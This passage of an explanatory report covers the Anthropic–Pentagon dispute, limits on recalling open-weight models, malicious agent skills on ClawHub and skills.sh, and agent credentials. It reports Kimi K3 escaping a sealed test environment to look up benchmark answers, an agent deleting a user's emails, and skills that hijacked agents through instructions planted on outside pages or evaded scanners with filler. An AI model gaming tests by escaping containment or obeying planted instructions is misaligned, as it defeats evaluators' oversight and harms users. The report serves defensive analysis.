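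The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition, but that those conclusions did not control a case under the 2018 law, a type of case Congress had assigned exclusively to the D.C. Circuit. The courts disagree on the Constitution. Lin found unlawful retaliation, but the D.C. majority held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Lin also required a hearing before the designation, while the majority accepted one afterwards because of the need to move quickly.

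The designation under the 2018 law therefore remained in force after the California ruling, and it still bars Anthropic from the Department's supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

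### How long removal took

Several civilian agencies cut off Claude almost at once. On 27 February, the day of the president's order, the General Services Administration announced the immediate suspension of Anthropic's models on USAi, a service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. Such blocks are quick because they close a connection without removing the model from the system it runs on.

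The Department of War gave itself six months to stop using Claude. Its contractors had also built Claude into their own products to varying degrees, so an order to the Department's staff would not be enough. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer what they sold to the government, without clear guidance on what to do about work Claude had helped produce. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

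Removal was uneven. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the measures before it, including the government-wide ban, but the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force. In April, according to news reports the court cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model. On 27 August, less than a week before the 180-day deadline, Lin still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use" when she discussed the Department's testing. This suggests removal took nearly the whole period, if not longer.

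Anthropic argued in court that if the Department had really feared sabotage, it would not have kept Claude in military systems for a six-month phase-out. But a customer that depends on a product and has no replacement ready would also be expected to delay removing it, so the delay is better evidence that the Department depended on Claude than that its fear was insincere.

### A safeguard or a dependency

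One reason to leave a developer some power over its model is what the developer knows about it. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes. When the developer runs the model on its own systems, it can enforce such limits by monitoring use and suspending access. But safeguards designed for the general public can also block legitimate work, as the refusals at the public health agency showed.

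On an isolated network, the same contractual limits depend almost entirely on the customer's good faith, because Anthropic could not see or stop a breach. It could sue if it learned of a breach some other way, train the next version differently, or decline to supply one, but none of these would stop an agent in the middle of a task. The limits may still influence what a customer plans and what its lawyers approve.

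The opposing argument is that a customer cannot rely on a supplier for vital work if that supplier may withdraw. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the Department's position at the oral argument in May was that Anthropic might, in Axios' words, "pull the plug at any time". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a mission-critical vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is an advocacy group, and he had filed a brief supporting the Department.

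This argument is strong when the developer serves the model, because a suspension could take effect during an operation. It is weaker for an installed copy, which keeps working after the relationship ends. The dangers are then slower to appear. The customer's model may fall behind newer ones, or its replacement may refuse to do something the old one did.

A required procedure can make a customer depend on the vendor even when the software does not. Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic denied seeking any approval role and proposed contract language saying it had no veto over operations. If Michael's account is accurate, a commander who wanted to stay within the contract could have had to wait for Anthropic to answer the phone, even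 though the company had no technical means of shutting off the model.

Customers can reduce their dependence on a supplier without excluding it. Anthropic said the Department had failed to consider several options, including acceptance criteria for new models, limits on the missions in which Claude could be used, and a move to other vendors. The D.C. majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every possible use by every main contractor.

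Acceptance tests are useful, but they only sample a model's behaviour, so they could miss a refusal that appears only in a rare situation. This is true of any supplier's model, including one sold for all lawful uses. A customer can limit the damage by keeping the old version installed until the new one has proved reliable, and by having a second supplier's model ready.

The contract should say how long the developer will keep supplying new versions and whether it must disclose changes to what the model refuses. It should also name someone on the customer's side who can receive a warning about a fault and shut the model down, because the developer will not be able to shut it down itself.

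## Releasing a model's weights to everyone

Anthropic knew who was running its model on the Department's network and could have warned them about a fault. A developer that publishes a model's weights may never learn who has a copy, because people can download the files and pass them on without contacting the developer.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served to users itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have stopped offering the model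 but could not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

### What the developer gives up and what it keeps

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer has powers over a model on its own servers, such as monitoring use and suspending customers, that it does not have over copies others download.

The developer can still publish a correction but cannot make anyone install it. A second Hugging Face account hosts a duplicate of *Kimi K2.5*, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to the documentation, Moonshot corrected an error in the template that formats the model's input on 29 January 2026. Anyone who had downloaded the earlier files kept the faulty template until they replaced it themselves.

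Some faults become known only after a model is released. Moonshot published the weights of a later model, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 drew scrutiny in August because it had escaped a sealed-off test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could still change the K3 it served to its own customers, but not the copies that others already had.

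The developer keeps some influence. It sets the licence terms, writes the original documentation and fully controls the version it hosts. It also decides what its next model will be like, which the D.C. Circuit treated as a form of control in Anthropic's case. That influence is weaker when the weights are public, because a user who dislikes the next model can keep training the old one or pay someone else to do it.

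### Who gains control

| Power | Who has it after release |
|---|---|
| Recall every copy | Nobody |
| Remove a public download | The site that hosts it, or the account that uploaded it |
| Suspend a user | A cloud company, for its own customers |
| See what the model is doing | Whoever runs that copy |
| Install a correction | Whoever runs that copy |
| Change the model | Anyone with the skill and the computing power |

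Most people who use a large open-weight model will not run it themselves. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* says running them takes considerable computing resources. People usually use such a model through a cloud company, which gains much of the power that the developer gave up. For example, Databricks, a data and AI company, has terms for Kimi models that let it suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a violation. A firm that chooses an open-weight model to avoid depending on the developer may therefore depend on its host instead, although it can switch to another host of the same model.

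People who modify a model can weaken its safeguards, deliberately or by accident, and then share the result with others who could not have made the change themselves. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave open who should answer when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes. In the EU, someone who modifies a model can take on a provider's duties if the change is large enough.

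Tse and colleagues regard the sites that distribute models (hubs) and the companies that deploy them as the main remaining places to check who uses a model and how. A hub can see who uploads a model and remove its page, but it doesn't see what happens on a downloader's own servers.

### Decisions that come before release

Since the developer cannot take the weights back, it has to settle several matters while it still controls the only copy.

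A developer can start by giving access in stages. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model because the risk stays acceptable even after others have modified it. For yellow-zone models, Tse and colleagues recommend a staged release or access only for vetted users. For red-zone models, the developer withholds the weights. New evidence can also move a model into the red zone after release, but by then only hosts, users and potential victims can do anything about it.

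The Chinese company Z.AI, which developed the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened hosted access more widely, and published the full weights only when the safety evaluations were complete. Moonshot also offered K3 on its own platform for eleven days before publishing the weights. Publishing the weights later gives the developer time to find faults while it can still withdraw the model, but it also gives the developer a temporary monopoly on hosting. A staged release is therefore not evidence of caution by itself, and whether a bad test result could still delay the weights also matters.

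Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to test versions that others might make by modifying the model, as well as the version it intends to publish. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing deliberately modified versions before release. Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted models with the same abilities, because hosted models have account checks and monitoring.

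Developers often compare a planned release with what is already available, reasoning that another model with the same abilities adds little risk. Tse and colleagues accept this comparison but warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of training. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole fields of science has produced lasting gaps in models' knowledge, but that filtering narrow topics has worked less well, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. A model may also be able to use knowledge it lacks when a document supplies it, which matters particularly for agents because many of them can search the web.

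The last of these decisions is which licence conditions to set. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone use, modify and sell the model free of charge, but a business that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in twelve months. The largest commercial products must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence requires users to obey the law but sets no other limits on what an agent may do with the model.

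Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the licence for the earlier K2 had only the display requirement. Moonshot could tighten the terms for K3, but this did not affect the copies of K2 that people had already obtained under the old terms.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tested the effect of leaving material out when it prepared K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. It introduced the model as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on Hugging Face.

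During development, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

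Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, built from recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to produce a working attack.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

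The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work when the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it together. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro solves well over twice as many tasks as K3.

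Moonshot's choice affects every copy of K3.1 Pro, including those run by people it will never hear of, whom safeguards on its own servers couldn't reach. But it had to decide how much of the skill to remove before it released the weights, and if 81% turns out to be too high, it can only train the next model differently. The test measured K3.1 Pro as released, so it doesn't show how much of the missing skill someone could restore with further training.

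Moonshot justifies K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking ability by comparing the model with closed ones. According to Maier, the company holds that open-weight models should not be better at hacking than the best existing models, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot adds that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

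Awkwardly, this principle raises the permitted level whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model. It also treats similar abilities as similar risks, although a closed developer can suspend an attacker's account and Moonshot can't. Still, Moonshot published results with and without the removal, which is more than most developers have done, so outsiders have specific results to dispute.

### Licences and records in the family tree

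An agent's maker may start from a model that several other people have already altered. They may have trained it further, compressed it to run on cheaper hardware, attached an add-on that adjusts it, or blended it with other models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped which models were derived from which among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face.

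For example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, and only two of those have derivatives of their own. The other 128 all descend from one of these two, so a flaw introduced in either could spread to a large part of the family without appearing in IBM's original.

Laufer and colleagues then compared the licences declared by 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence changed in about 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive licences or "copyleft" licences, which require derivatives to stay open. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the original agreement, which prohibits certain uses. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT,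 neither of which contains such conditions.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement. Habit could also explain the pattern, because more than 60% of the licences declared on the site are already permissive, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT. A modifier who puts a new licence label on a model does not cancel the original developer's conditions, so a company that reads only the newest label may break an older licence without knowing it.

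Original developers seem to be adding restrictions. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study, found that licences with acceptable-use policies were replacing those that allow any use, measured by share of downloads. It also found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified at least twice.

Documentation also gets shorter. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the page describing a model's uses and limits, is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card can be adequate, since it can refer readers to the parent's card for everything that has stayed the same. But the parent's card doesn't cover what the modifier changed or whether anyone tested the model afterwards.

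The family trees also depend on what uploaders declare, so a renamed copy with no stated parent doesn't appear in the right place. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's ancestry from its weights or find a hidden mark its developer put there, but Tse and colleagues caution that people can defeat both methods with some effort.

It is much easier to keep a record from the start. Anyone who accepts an agent built on an open-weight model can ask for the following:

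- The download address and exact version of the model, with a checksum (a short code computed from the files that changes if they do).
- The name of each earlier model in the line, and who modified it.
- The licence of every one of those models, not only the latest.
- The tests that someone ran after the last modification.
- The person who watches for corrections and decides whether to install them.

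### Withdrawing a model and enforcing its licence

Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (November 2026) that Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks. The hub made this decision, not the developer of an original model. In July, it had been hosting more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, and many were still available after it took down the cyberattack model.

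Taking down a model's page makes the model harder to find, and casual users may give up, but it does not affect the copies people already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that determined users can still get a withdrawn model if someone has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere. For example, if Moonshot deleted its own page for Kimi K2.5, the duplicate would still be there unless Hugging Face or the owner of the account hosting it removed it too.

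A developer can withdraw a hosted model far more thoroughly than one whose weights are public. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone and restored access in stages until 1 July. No developer could carry out such an order for weights that are already public. Some people feared that California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which would in effect prohibit open release.

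A developer could instead end a user's licence, but this works only if the developer learns of the breach, identifies the user and can sue in a court with power over them. No developer appears to have publicly forced someone to stop using an open-weight model by ending their licence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited, as evidence that licence restrictions offer little practical security once the weights are public.

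K3's licence has no termination clause, although it gives permission only to those who meet its conditions. Those conditions target companies that Moonshot could realistically pursue. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot has a fair chance of collecting what it is owed from a large cloud company, which has a known address, published prices and a reputation to protect, but much less chance of finding an anonymous user who runs a copy at home.

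### The case for openness

The same features that prevent a recall also protect users from losing access. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, its customers lost access through no fault of their own. Someone running an open-weight model on their own servers could have kept using it even if its developer had received a similar order. A hospital or public agency that has built its work around an agent may therefore have a strong reason to keep a copy of the model.

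Running a copy locally also lets users keep sensitive data on their own premises and use the agent where the internet connection is unreliable. They can adapt the model to a language or specialist task that the original developer neglected. Security teams also benefit. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that Hugging Face used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 in its defence during the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

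Outsiders can also inspect the model itself. Some research into how models work requires direct access to their weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. But weights alone do not show everything about how a model was made. NVIDIA states on its K3 page that Moonshot's documentation does not disclose the specific datasets used in pretraining, so customers can examine how K3 behaves but cannot check what it was trained on.

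Releasing the weights also lets suppliers compete to host the model. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison counted seven companies offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, so the immediate benefit was continuity rather than lower prices. If one host suspends a customer or goes out of business, the customer can move its agent to another without testing an unfamiliar model. Moonshot's licence limits this somewhat, because the larger hosts need Moonshot's agreement.

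Users now give up less performance for this independence than they once did. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed since the previous year's edition, and estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. Moonshot rated K3.1 Pro as weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, just below the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and above the 58.2% of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

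As open-weight models get closer to the frontier, the case for using them grows stronger, but mistakes at release also become more serious. A developer that publishes a near-frontier model permanently gives away abilities that closed developers guard with account checks and monitoring. Defenders get those abilities too, but they need time to find and fix flaws that an attacker could exploit on the first day.

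## Distributing agents and add-ons through a marketplace

Hugging Face can take down a model's page, but it can't delete the copies people have downloaded. A marketplace that distributes agent software as files has the same problem, and those files run on a user's computer with whatever access the agent has there. A marketplace that runs the agent itself can switch it off for everyone.

### What customers install

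A marketplace may list whole agents, such as the travel-booking agent that user E found in marketplace D, or add-ons for an agent the customer already has. One type of add-on is a connector, a program that links the agent to an outside service such as email. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard from November 2024, and are called MCP servers. Another type is a skill, a folder that equips an agent for a particular job. Its main file contains instructions in ordinary language, and the folder may also include scripts.

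Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have adopted the format. The registry skills.sh alone lists more than a million skills, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*.

When an agent starts, it reads the name and description of every installed skill. If a request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's instructions and runs any script they call for. It receives the script's output but doesn't need to read the code. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL showed the danger with a skill that supposedly converted images to GIFs. Its script downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files while returning harmless output to the agent.

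According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a user installs a skill by copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills, and the skill then runs with the files, network connection and credentials the agent already has. Skill authors can declare which tools a skill uses, but the format doesn't require them to, and programs treat the declaration differently. Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Code applies it when authorising tools, while the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it. A restriction that worked in a buyer's trial may therefore have no effect in the program the buyer later uses.

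### One listing from submission to removal

Suppose a publisher offers an invoice-sorting skill on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails.

1. Submission. The publisher chooses the name, description and files. In early 2026, ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. Li and colleagues found no marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity.
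2. Review. ClawHub decides whether people can download the skill. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that the registry had begun checking every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. According to OpenClaw, it compares a fingerprint of the files with VirusTotal's database and sends unfamiliar skills for analysis by a language model. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones.
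3. Installation. The user decides whether to install the skill, and a single approval covers every later session. The user and the maker of the agent's program determine what the skill can reach. A skill runs in a sealed-off space on Anthropic's hosted service, but can have the user's full privileges in Claude Code unless the user turns on isolation.
4. Update. The publisher can change the skill. The user's earlier approval carries over, because it attaches to the skill and not to a particular version. ClawHub rescans active skills daily and can block a version that has become malicious.
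5. Removal. ClawHub can hide, quarantine or revoke the listing, ban the publisher's account and cancel its access tokens, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. It does not repair other people's skills, and it refers reports of flaws in their code to the publisher. None of the powers in these rules reaches a copy on a user's computer, so the user has to delete it.

ClawHub can withdraw its own approval after an update, but the user's approval stands until the user withdraws it. Jenkins and colleagues write that future models of responsibility for agents need to specify, among other things, who may suspend or revoke an approval after a change.

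### Delisting and disabling

Delisting removes an agent or add-on from a marketplace, which stops new installations from that source. Disabling stops the copies already in use.

OpenAI could do both with ChatGPT plugins, an early kind of add-on. It ran ChatGPT, and each plugin's maker ran the plugin on its own servers, so users had no plugin code on their computers. OpenAI also reviewed every plugin before listing it. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and shut down the whole system on 9 April.

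| Power | Marketplace runs the agent | Marketplace distributes files |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new installations | Marketplace | Marketplace, for its own listing only |
| Stop copies in use | Marketplace | Each user |
| Deliver a correction | Marketplace, to everyone at once | Publisher offers it; each user's settings determine whether it arrives |
| See what the agent does | Marketplace, within its privacy terms | User, if the program keeps logs |
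| Keep using it after removal | Nobody | Anyone with a copy |

As with hosted models, if the marketplace wrongly judges an agent malicious and disables it, every customer loses it at once, while a local copy keeps working.

Even a local copy may depend on someone's server, which gives outsiders another way to stop it. In February 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* described 40 skills that sent users to a fake OpenClaw website to download malware. The cloud company Vercel, which hosted the site, took it offline. Every copy of those skills then pointed to a dead page, although nobody had changed the copies. The takedown didn't help users who had already installed the malware, and attackers can move to another address.

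The same dependence can leave the publisher with more control over an installed skill than the marketplace has. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a ClawHub skill called money-radar, which offered advice on banks and brokers. Each time someone used it, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from an outside website, with links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher could change what the agents recommended by editing that list, without updating the skill.

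### The ClawHub audits

The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the ClawHub registry and disclosed the results on 1 February 2026. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 skills, about 12%, were malicious and that 335 of these appeared to come from one campaign. By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, but their share had fallen below 8% because the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

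In the main campaign, a skill's instructions told the user to first install a supposedly required program, which was malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and private files. Some of the skills were named with misspellings of "ClawHub", and others posed as software updaters. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found such a fake requirement in 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub repositories. The trick makes malware harder for a registry to detect because the malware can be stored elsewhere, leaving only a link and a plausible sentence to scan.

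Other counts differ widely. Li and colleagues report that by 5 February another security team, Antiy CERT, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 by hand in an older copy of the registry, but that is a minimum because its researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. Koi sells protection against malicious add-ons and so benefits from alarming figures, but it published the names of all 341 skills, so others can check its work.

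Marketplaces' own warnings are a poor measure of how many skills are malicious. According to *Context Matters* (2026), ClawHub reported 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. Either many skills are malicious or the scanners raise many false alarms. The rates differ so much that a buyer can't assume a warning means the same thing on two sites.

Koi sent ClawHub its list for removal, and the registry introduced the VirusTotal scans that month. Unit 42 reports that ClawHub has since removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. Some skills returned or remained available. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill removed on 3 February while a renamed variant stayed up and gathered nearly 100 installations. OpenSourceMalware found that ClawHub's public backup on GitHub, a site for sharing code, still contained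 skills the registry had deleted, so people who copied the backup received them too.

Scanning did not catch every harmful skill either. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that ClawHub had not blocked. One contained 22 megabytes of filler, which put it over many scanners' file size limit. Another had received a "Pass" even though it used the same fake requirement as the February campaign. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the failure rate can't be calculated.

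Copies that people had already installed stayed installed. Koi released a tool called Clawdex that compares a user's installed skills with its list of malicious ones, but it helps only people who hear about it and run it. Deleting a malicious skill may not be enough, because some of the fake updating tools scheduled a recurring job on the computer that kept contacting the attackers' server after the skill was gone. Li and colleagues add that a skill can write new instructions into the files an agent reads whenever it starts, and these instructions also remain after the skill is deleted.

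### Changes after the review

A connector called postmark-mcp shows how long trust in an early version can last. It let agents send email through Postmark, an email service. A developer had copied Postmark's own connector and, without the company's involvement, published the copy under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages.

The first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server, according to The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025). Even a careful inspection of an earlier version would have found nothing wrong.

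When Koi contacted the developer, he did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but existing copies kept forwarding mail and their users had no clean version to update to. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, guessing that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, so the true figure could be very different. Postmark could only warn people to remove the connector, check their email logs and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

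A larger campaign on skills.sh followed in July 2026. Attackers copied genuine skills under similar names, waited for downloads to build up and then added code that stole credentials. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the install counter for these skills passed 1.7 million. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, this figure counts downloads, not separate victims. It may also be inflated, since the security company Mitiga showed in February that it could push up a skill's download count on the same site.

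The account behind the July campaign also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Zenity Labs reports that defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The campaign's skills were trending on skills.sh on 11 July and again later that month. Software registries have had years to build a community of people who check new packages, while skill registries were less than a year old.

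Removing the skills took more than one company because skills.sh is an index, and the files are in outside repositories. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, both removed material. Li and colleagues say the response came less than twelve hours after notification. Copies remained in other repositories and on users' machines. A faster response would have prevented some installations, but it would not have removed the skills from machines that already had them.

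An attacker can sometimes change what a skill does without updating it. In June 2026, the company Air Security submitted a skill to an open-source repository, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it. After the review, harmful instructions appeared on an outside documentation page that the skill consulted. Every scanner cleared the skill, and the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Many skills could be vulnerable to the same method, because a survey that Li and colleagues cite found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills relied on untrusted outside sources for instructions.

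### What the law asks of marketplaces

Perez surveyed forty legal instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that none fully explained how to coordinate stopping an AI system, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume. A law that only required marketplaces to delist dangerous agents would not affect the copies people already have.

The EU AI Act places duties on distributors, but Jenkins and colleagues caution that rules written for fixed roles fit poorly when an agent combines a model, a program and skills from different parties. Whether a marketplace must pay for harm caused by a defective listing is a separate question of liability.

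Users depend largely on a marketplace's promises to warn them about malicious content. OpenClaw's *Security* commits ClawHub to disclose publicly if a platform failure lets such content reach users. It is less clear whether the promise covers a malicious skill that a working scanner missed.

### Checks and their blind spots

ClawHub's audit page gives buyers two separate ratings. The status, from "Pass" to "Malicious", is the registry's advice on how to act on the audit result. The risk level describes how much power the skill would have when used as intended. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a legitimate publishing tool may be marked for review just because it can post from the user's account. A buyer should therefore read the findings behind a rating.

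| Who | Check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Read the instructions, the description and every script | Code or instructions that the skill fetches later |
| Buyer | Confirm the publisher on the company's own website | A genuine publisher who turns malicious, or whose account someone steals |
| Buyer | Keep a fixed version and inspect each update before installing it | Changes to outside web pages and packages; the delay also holds back security fixes |
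| Buyer | Try the skill in a sealed-off space with invented data | Harmful behaviour that begins after the trial |
| Buyer | Monitor which outside servers the skill contacts | Theft through a service the skill normally uses |
| Marketplace | Scan the files for malware | Malware stored elsewhere, oversized files and harmful requests in ordinary language |
| Marketplace | Rescan listings every day | Changes outside the listed files |
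| Marketplace | Verify publishers' identities | Stolen accounts and publishers who later change their behaviour |
| Marketplace | Remove the listing and search for renamed copies | Copies in other repositories and on users' machines |

Download counts and ratings don't belong among these checks, because attackers can inflate them.

A registry that distributes files could still gain some power to disable them if the agent's program checked a list of revoked skills each time it started and refused to load any on the list. This check would have stopped many of the copies that the ClawHub and skills.sh removals left behind. But the registry could also disable skills by mistake, and the check would fail if the user turned it off or the malware had already installed itself elsewhere on the computer.

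Until registries offer something like this, a buyer needs a record of which skills and connectors are installed, in which versions and on which machines, to find the copies when a warning arrives. After deleting them, the buyer should inspect the agent's startup files and the computer's scheduled jobs, and replace every credential the agent could read.

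## Lending an agent keys to accounts

A malicious skill does most of its damage through accounts the agent can already use. The agent's credential for a mailbox, bank account or cloud database determines what the agent can do there and for how long.

### Keys and tokens

Programs use an online service through its API. A program sends an API key with each request, a long string of characters that identifies the account, much as a password does when a person logs in. Many keys let a program do everything the account holder can do, and they keep working until someone cancels them.

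An access token is a similar string, but a service usually issues it to one program, for certain actions and a limited time. The permitted actions are called the token's scope. A calendar token might let a program read events but not change them.

Anyone who copies an ordinary key or token can use it, because the service checks only the string. Some services tie a token to a private key that the program never sends, so a copy of the token is useless without that key.

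The quickest way to give an agent access to an account is to paste the owner's key into its program, but the agent's requests to the service are then indistinguishable from the owner's. With delegation, the owner has the service issue a separate token that identifies the agent, limits what it can do, and expires.

| | Owner's own key | Token issued to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the service's logs | The owner | The agent, acting for the owner |
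| What the agent can do | Everything the key allows | Only what the scope allows |
| When access ends | When someone cancels the key | At expiry, or earlier if someone revokes the token |
| What else stops on cancellation | Every other program that uses the key | Nothing |

If a supplier receives the same payment twice and the agent used its owner's key, the bank's log shows both payments as the owner's. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, concludes that accountability is lost both when an agent reuses its user's token and when it holds a broad, permanent API key. People still do both, partly because some services offer no narrower form of access.

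### Delegation through OAuth

OAuth 2.0, a standard from 2012, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. For example, a user could let a scheduling agent manage a calendar hosted by another company.

1. The agent's maker registers its program with the calendar company, which gives the program an identifier.
2. The program sends the user's browser to the calendar company's website, with a list of the permissions it wants.
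3. The user logs in there and approves or refuses the request. The agent never receives the password.
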